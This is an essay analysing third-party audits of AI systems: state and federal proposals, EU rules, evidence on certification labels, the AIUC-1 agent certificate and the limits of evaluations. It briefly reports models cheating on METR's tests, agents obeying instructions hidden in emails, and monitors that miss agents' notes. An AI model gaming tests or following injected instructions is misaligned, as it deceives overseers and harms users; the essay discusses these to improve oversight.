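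Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, avoid specified conflicts of interest, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that frontier AI had no criteria that were both accepted and sufficiently detailed. The first Illinois auditors will therefore partly decide what the law means in practice. Because the developer hires the auditor, it could look for a firm that interprets the law leniently.

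Lawyers are already preparing companies for the audits. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit. It suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial could lead a developer to fix its problems early, but it could also show the developer which auditor is lenient, and nobody outside would know about the trial.

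### Licensing in California and Virginia

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring audits of frontier developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws enacted in 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the legal name for outside AI assessors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

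Registration shows who an auditor is, but says little about whether it is any good. The standards from SB 813's working groups will matter more, and much depends on who sits in those groups. A ban on unregistered audits could also do harm if California defined "audit" too broadly, since it might then stop a university researcher from testing a public chatbot. (The Transparency Coalition campaigns for AI legislation, and its staff testified in hearings on the California bills.)

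Virginia is at an earlier stage and does not yet license AI auditors. Its HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing IVOs and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

Illinois will require audits but has set up no licensing body to decide who is competent to do them. California will register auditors, though its frontier law doesn't require anyone to hire one. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor from the California register, which might make up slightly for the lack of licensing in Illinois.

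### Outside evaluation in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and red-team those models, but lets them do the work themselves. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply, calls for signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators.

There are two main exceptions. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company some reason not to search too hard. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without making clear what that includes.

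These evaluators test a model for particular dangers but don't have to reach a conclusion about the company, so most of their work is evaluation rather than a full audit. The EU has much stronger penalties than Illinois. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

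The Act often relies on self-assessment for ordinary products. A vendor of hiring software will have to check that its product meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment), but can generally do this internally. New York City's bias audit is narrower, but someone other than the vendor must do it. Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before they go into use and after significant changes.

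### Proposals for a federal law

The most detailed US plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. It would require each large frontier developer to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

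The draft goes beyond Illinois's Act by requiring auditors to assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows them. They count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private auditor would have great difficulty calculating this, and some alarming models could pass. For example, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass because the expected damage is $50 billion, even though the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

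The rules on access are much clearer. On request, the developer must give the auditor access to unredacted records, systems, staff and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer can impose only narrow security rules, and the audit report must describe any material limit on access. If the auditor learns that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must tell CAISI within seven days, and the company then has seven days to respond. This would largely solve the problem of out-of-date findings, at least for the regulator.

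The public would see less than in Illinois. Audit reports would go to CAISI, which would publish only summaries of the combined findings, and the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. A hospital choosing between two chatbots couldn't find out which developer had the worse audit and would have to trust CAISI to act on the reports.

Under the draft, a developer that failed to hire an IVO or refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but there is no comparable fine for doing badly in the audit. The developer would have to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether that is enough. CAISI could write rules that require corrective action in some circumstances, but the draft doesn't specify which.

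The draft would give auditors unusual protection from lawsuits. If a model they had examined caused a catastrophe, people could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would risk a claim for billions of dollars to earn a $1 million fee. But the draft also protects careless auditors. An auditor's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence, so CAISI would have to be willing to revoke licences. A cap on damages would have given auditors a stronger reason to be careful.

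The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would let them regulate what happens once a model is in use. Illinois's audits cover both, so courts might have to decide how much of the audit requirement still applied. If little of it did, a more demanding audit that the public couldn't read could replace the published reports.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is the biggest difference from the other schemes, because the government could act on an adverse finding before the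 model existed. That power would also make each finding far more important to the developer and so increase the pressure on evaluators.

### Arguments for compulsory audits

The main argument for requiring audits by law is that developers have too little incentive to get them voluntarily. A developer pays for an audit and bears the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be harmed. *Check Before Launch*, by the US think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting through CAISI or IVOs, partly because government agencies have classified information that could affect whether a model is safe to release. Third Way says it doesn't want to slow development or give the government a standing veto over models, which it considers already the status quo.

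A legal requirement also protects companies that would accept an audit anyway. The fee is a small part of what a company gives up by volunteering, because published findings can also hurt its reputation. After Anthropic let METR assess how far AI was speeding up its research, the headlines were about Anthropic. Journalists would have had no such findings to report about a rival that had allowed no comparable assessment. If every large developer had to publish, openness would do much less damage to a company's reputation. This argument supports mandatory publication more strongly than mandatory audits, since a confidential audit causes no such embarrassment.

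### Arguments against compulsory audits

One practical objection is that there aren't enough auditors. A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is serious but manageable. If nine developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit took 15 people three months, the work would occupy about 68 people full-time. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field had a few hundred people, but many of them work for governments or have ties to a developer, and continuous monitoring would need far more staff. Firms have little reason to train auditors until they know that someone will have to hire them. Illinois's requirement, which is delayed until 2028, gives firms a reason to train auditors and time to do it.

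Others worry that large companies will use the rules to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Desai, who supports outside assessment, also warns that expensive requirements could exclude smaller developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.005% for one with $20 billion. However, the Illinois Act and the federal draft both exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the audit requirement.

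Capture seems more likely when the standards are being written. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If Congress later turned those into law, six large companies would have written the criteria for themselves and their future competitors. So voluntary self-regulation doesn't avoid capture, and may make it easier.

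The best argument against detailed rules is that the technology and the tests keep changing. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes reliable evaluation as an open problem, with little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, though it doesn't reject outside assessment. A law that named today's tests could soon force auditors to run useless ones. Even the 10²⁶ threshold may become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

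The federal draft partly addresses this by letting auditors choose their methods. To get a licence, an IVO must explain how its tests will keep up with new models, and CAISI must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. The audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to review the requirement, but because the first audit would be due only after a year, there would be time for just four or five rounds of audits. Auditors might hesitate to hire staff for a market that could disappear, and a developer could try to wait out the law.

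These objections mostly concern how much the law should fix in advance. Legislators don't need to know which tests will matter in 2029 to require access, publication and an auditor the company didn't choose. Thresholds and test methods change faster, so a regulator should set and revise them at least once a year. It is harder still to judge whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable, and auditors could begin by publishing their reasoning before a regulator attaches penalties to the answer.

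## Effects on trust, adoption and shared learning

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, but the audit attracts customers only if it improves their opinion of the product. Supporters hope that audits will do this, and that businesses and the public will then use AI more readily.

More trust isn't always an improvement. Trusting a system means being willing to rely on it without being able to check or control everything it does, and that trust is justified if it matches the system's reliability. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time and staff catch 80% of them, so 0.4% of all answers mislead a patient. The hospital then buys an audited chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time, but the certificate makes staff less careful and they catch only 50% of the errors. Now 0.5% of answers mislead a patient, which is more than before even though the new chatbot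 makes fewer errors.

### The adoption argument

The argument that audits lead to justified adoption goes roughly as follows:

1. Buyers can't judge for themselves how safe or reliable an AI system is.
2. A credible audit can tell them.
3. Buyers see the result, understand it and act on it.
4. Safer companies therefore win customers from less safe ones.
5. Companies then invest more in safety, and people adopt AI where they have good reason to.

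There is good evidence that buyers can't judge AI systems. Customers of unofficial resellers, for example, paid for one model and got another. Audits can be credible on narrow claims, such as how often software misclassifies darker-skinned women, but they are much less credible on broad ones, such as whether a developer's overall risk is low.

There is little direct evidence that safer AI companies win customers. The closest comes from Los Angeles restaurants, where an A for hygiene brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Most of the related research on AI has looked at whether ordinary people act on the labels they see. A bank that buys software can ask for the full audit report and pay someone to read it, so large buyers are probably more likely than the public to act on what they see.

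### Do labels change people's trust?

Some studies find that labels work. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302, and concluded that labels can communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. People also trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. This loss of trust could hurt small developers who have good products but can't afford an audit, as well as companies with unsafe systems.

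Other studies find little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German body best known for checking cars. A third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI worked correctly, and the fourth got a certified human adviser.

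| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

The differences in trust and investment between the AI groups were small enough to be due to chance, and each explained only about 0.3% of the variation between people. The experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants read what each kind of assurance did not guarantee, and these caveats may have made the labels less persuasive. Participants' trust changed much more after they learned whether the investment had made or lost money.

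Who issues a seal or label may partly explain why the studies disagree. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in AI, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular idea, and views on companies certifying themselves were mixed.

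#### How much job seekers value a bias audit

Stated trust may not affect what people choose. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) gave 1,919 US job seekers eight choices each between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
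|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, rather than AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, rather than 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, rather than AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

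Between two otherwise similar systems, job seekers would choose the audited one over the unaudited one about 57% of the time. They cared more about what they could do if the system rejected them than about the audit. They also valued the audit about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. This may be reasonable, because a bias audit looks for differences between groups, and a system can make many mistakes without being biased.

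These results don't transfer easily to the market for hiring tools, because employers choose the tool and applicants have to accept it. An employer might gain more goodwill from offering human review than from commissioning an audit.

#### Can people tell a strong audit from a weak one?

Wang and colleagues described the audit only as "available" or "not available", so their experiment can't show whether job seekers would prefer a thorough one. The robo-advisor experiment comes closer to testing whether stronger evidence earns more trust. Participants trusted an adviser with a mathematical proof that it always respects its users' risk preferences about as much as one with a certificate that it meets a standard, although the proof is much stronger evidence on that point. They felt surer that they understood how the verified adviser worked than how a third adviser, presented without such information,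 worked, although they hadn't been shown the proof.

De Almeida and colleagues found that a label listing principles of trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain one did. The extra text described what the label stood for, but not how carefully anyone had checked. If buyers respond to wording like this, a company can gain more trust by redesigning its label than by paying for a better audit. The earlier Bayes calculation showed that a pass should be much more reassuring if the audit rarely passes flawed systems, but people can't tell from a logo how often it does.

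Labels can also create beliefs about things that nobody checked. Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 which found that WebTrust, a seal covering online shops' business and security practices, also raised customers' expectations of the products.

This evidence only modestly supports the adoption argument. Labels sometimes make people more willing to use AI, but almost no evidence suggests that they lead people to choose better-audited systems. Professional buyers might be better at choosing them, and a certificate for AI agents now depends on these buyers.

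### AIUC-1 and the market for certified agents

AI agents take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing bookings, as well as answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard for agents in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

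The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop the standard, says certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC and the vendor agree on which agents to assess, and AIUC looks for gaps in the agents' controls and helps the vendor close them. Schellman, which partners with AIUC, says it then collects the audit evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate.

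In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. They call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two complement each other because SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls, such as who can reach customer data, and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does. A vendor with well-protected servers could still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, since the AICPA has proposed an update that is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

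AIUC retests certified agents every quarter. If a flaw appears at a random time, the next test will be about six and a half weeks away on average, compared with 26 weeks if testing were annual. But Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest retest results. Buyers should also check which agent, tools and model version the auditor examined, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to certify. Vendors can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

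*ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests in a row, it could still fail against 0.06% of similar attacks, or 60 in 100,000. Real attackers may also try something that the simulations didn't include.

#### Insurance as a check on the certifier

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps vendors fix problems before judging the result, which is uncomfortably close to reviewing its own work. Vendors choose their auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient.

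AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified bad agents, because it would have to pay the claims. This is a real incentive to certify carefully, and most certifiers don't have it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has an insurance policy for its voice agents that depends on AIUC-1 certification.

The insurance gives AIUC a financial reason to reject a weak agent only when the expected claims exceed the income from certifying it. Suppose the agent would bring AIUC $50,000 a year in fees and premiums. If its flaws created a 2% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected cost would be $20,000 and AIUC would still profit from certifying it. At a 10% chance, AIUC would expect to lose $50,000. A startup that wants to grow quickly might also accept some losses to sign up well-known customers, and harm that the policy doesn't cover costs it nothing directly. The insurance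 therefore makes the certificate more credible on the risk of large insured losses than on problems such as an agent treating some customers rudely because of their accent.

#### Who has bought it

Several companies have announced AIUC-1 certification. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported in May that Fieldguide had added AIUC-1 to its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. KPMG says it is the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. According to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), BlackLine said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate.

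These announcements show that vendors expect the certificate to help them sell, or at least worry about lacking one. They aren't evidence that customers bought more or that the certified agents are safer than competing ones. Being first also stops being a selling point once rivals are certified too. In the Fieldguide announcement, Schellman's chief executive, Desai, praised the rigour of the product's testing. Buyers should be wary when someone from an audit firm helps to promote a certified product. Desai has separately warned that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

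Website privacy seals are an earlier example of this kind of market going badly. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal sold by TRUSTe, a US company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The apparent reason was that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable and TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep them out. Sites with a stricter competitor's seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014, TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases.

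AIUC-1 involves far more testing than TRUSTe's seal did, so it may avoid the same result. But TRUSTe's customers couldn't see that the reviews weren't happening. AIUC could prevent that by publishing the date and result of every quarterly retest, including failed ones.

### What companies can learn from each other's audits

Audits could make AI safer even if customers ignored them, because a finding or method from one audit can change what other developers or auditors do.

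Suppose six developers have the same flaw and each one's auditor has an independent 30% chance of finding it. If the auditors keep their findings secret, an average of 1.8 developers will learn of the flaw. If any auditor who finds it warns all six, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that they will all learn of it, and the average rises to 5.3.

Some lessons already spread in this way. METR found that models were cheating on its tests, and OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators now cites one of those cases as a reason to check for cheating. An auditor who has seen a monitoring system fail at one company can also test for the same weakness at the next, without saying where they first saw it.

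Smaller organisations may benefit most from a standard process, because many lack the resources to design their own checks. Kim and colleagues argue that such a process creates consistent expectations and shared best practices in a way that one-off audits can't. They also learned from two trials and six expert interviews that the process needs to be flexible and that its timing matters. However, a shared checklist can spread unproven advice as easily as good advice. Kim and colleagues assume that better development processes lead to better systems, and say that testing this properly would take long-term studies across many fields.

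#### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot was designed to produce shared lessons. In 2025 the country's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The tests covered finished applications in areas such as healthcare and finance, rather than the underlying models.

The pilot's main lesson was that the risks worth testing depend on where an organisation uses the application. For example, a tool that summarises medical records can do harm by leaving out an allergy, and a general test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests wouldn't detect that. Testers also found that suitable test data rarely existed, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases with help from people who knew the work.

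Checking only the final output was often not enough. If an application retrieves a document and then summarises it, a wrong answer could come from either step, so testers need to see both to know what to fix. Many testers used another language model to score the answers because people couldn't read them all. The pilot concluded that this can work if the scoring instructions are careful and people check a sample of the scores.

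These are useful practical lessons, but they came from volunteers, and the pilot didn't measure whether the applications became safer. It also paired each organisation with a tester rather than giving several testers the same application, so it couldn't show how often competent testers would disagree. A second pilot could usefully measure this, since buyers can't compare reports if the result depends heavily on who did the test.

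#### The UK's roadmap

The UK government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, identifies four reasons the market isn't working better. Customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance services, too few people have the right mix of skills, auditors struggle to get the information they need, and the tools aren't developing fast enough.

The government planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need and set out what information companies should give them. It saw professional certification or registration of individual auditors as a promising later step. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, about a sixth of the AI Security Institute's annual budget.

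Audits may do less for adoption if buyers who can't judge AI systems can't judge auditors either, because they won't know whether to trust a certificate. Certifying individual auditors would help, but a voluntary code probably won't change the behaviour of firms that attract clients by being lenient. The plan to define auditors' access to information is more promising, because a careful firm could then cite an agreed minimum when a client refused to show it something.

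#### Confidentiality

An auditor who shares lessons might also reveal trade secrets. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence for fear of helping competitors.

Auditors can often share what they learn without revealing a company's secrets. For example, the advice "check whether the monitor also reads the agent's notes" would help every developer and reveals almost nothing about the company where the auditor learned it. Airline pilots in the United States report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. AI auditors could do something similar, although with only about nine leading developers, readers might guess which one a report describes. Contracts could therefore list the kinds of lessons an auditor may share after the audit, such as test methods and common weaknesses, and give the company a short period to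 object to particular details.

#### Shared blind spots

Sharing has a drawback if everyone ends up using the same tests. The example with six developers assumed that the auditors' chances of finding the flaw were independent. If they all ran an identical test, they would all find it or all miss it. The chance that nobody found it would rise from 12% to 70%, and sharing the results would add nothing.

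*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers this problem when AI systems audit other AI systems. If the audited system misses a fault with probability p_A, the auditor misses it with probability p_B, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

If two checks each miss 20% of faults independently, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the second check is much less useful than it seems. When the checks are done by two models from the same developer, their misses may be highly correlated because the models learned from similar data.

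An easy test could be especially dangerous if everyone copies it. The paper cites a provider of verification tools that found changes in 298 web pages, 294 of which were still exactly the same size. Comparing only the sizes would have missed almost every change, and having more auditors use the same method would not have helped.

Sharing findings widely is therefore better than making everyone use the same methods. Auditors need some common tests so that buyers can compare results, but each should also spend part of every audit on tests of its own. A regulator could check whether this works by secretly planting the same flaw in systems that several auditors examine and counting how many auditors miss it.

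### Do evaluations give false reassurance?

Some critics think AI evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that testing reduces risk only if somebody must act on a bad result, and usually nobody has to. The Belfer Center found binding action after only one of 211 adverse findings. Developers can also point to their outside testers as a sign of responsibility. Money and talented people go into evaluations instead of campaigns for binding rules, and evaluators who depend on developers for access may avoid saying publicly how dangerous they think the technology is.

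The critics' deepest objection is that the burden of proof falls on evaluators. Evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer carries on unless they find it. Since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the critics say developers should have to prove their work is safe before continuing.

The burden of proof affects how many dangerous models are released and how many safe ones are withheld. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests identify six of them. If developers may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they will release four dangerous ones. Now suppose they may release only models that they can show to be safe, and they manage this for 30 of the 90 safe models and, by mistake, for one dangerous model. They will then release only one dangerous model, but the public will go without 60 safe ones. That loss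 may be too great for an ordinary chatbot, but it seems worth accepting for a model that could kill millions of people.

Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators decide who has the burden of proof. In most countries a new product is legal until a law restricts it, so closing every evaluation group wouldn't oblige developers to prove anything. Enforcing a stricter law would also require people who can check a developer's proof. US drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration employs experts to examine their evidence. Evaluation groups are building the skills such a regulator would need for AI. Some evaluators also reject the role of giving reassurance, and the AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to declare any system "safe".

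This is a good answer to the criticism that evaluations put the burden of proof on the public, but a weaker one to the criticism that they give false reassurance. The WebTrust seal raised expectations about things it didn't cover, and a politician who hears that "independent experts tested the model" could similarly see less need for a law. But evaluators have also published some of the most alarming evidence about AI, which may have made laws more likely. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

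Evaluators can still make their work harder to misuse. If they think no existing test could show a model to be safe, they should say so in the first paragraph of the report and refuse contracts that let the developer omit this caveat from its announcement.
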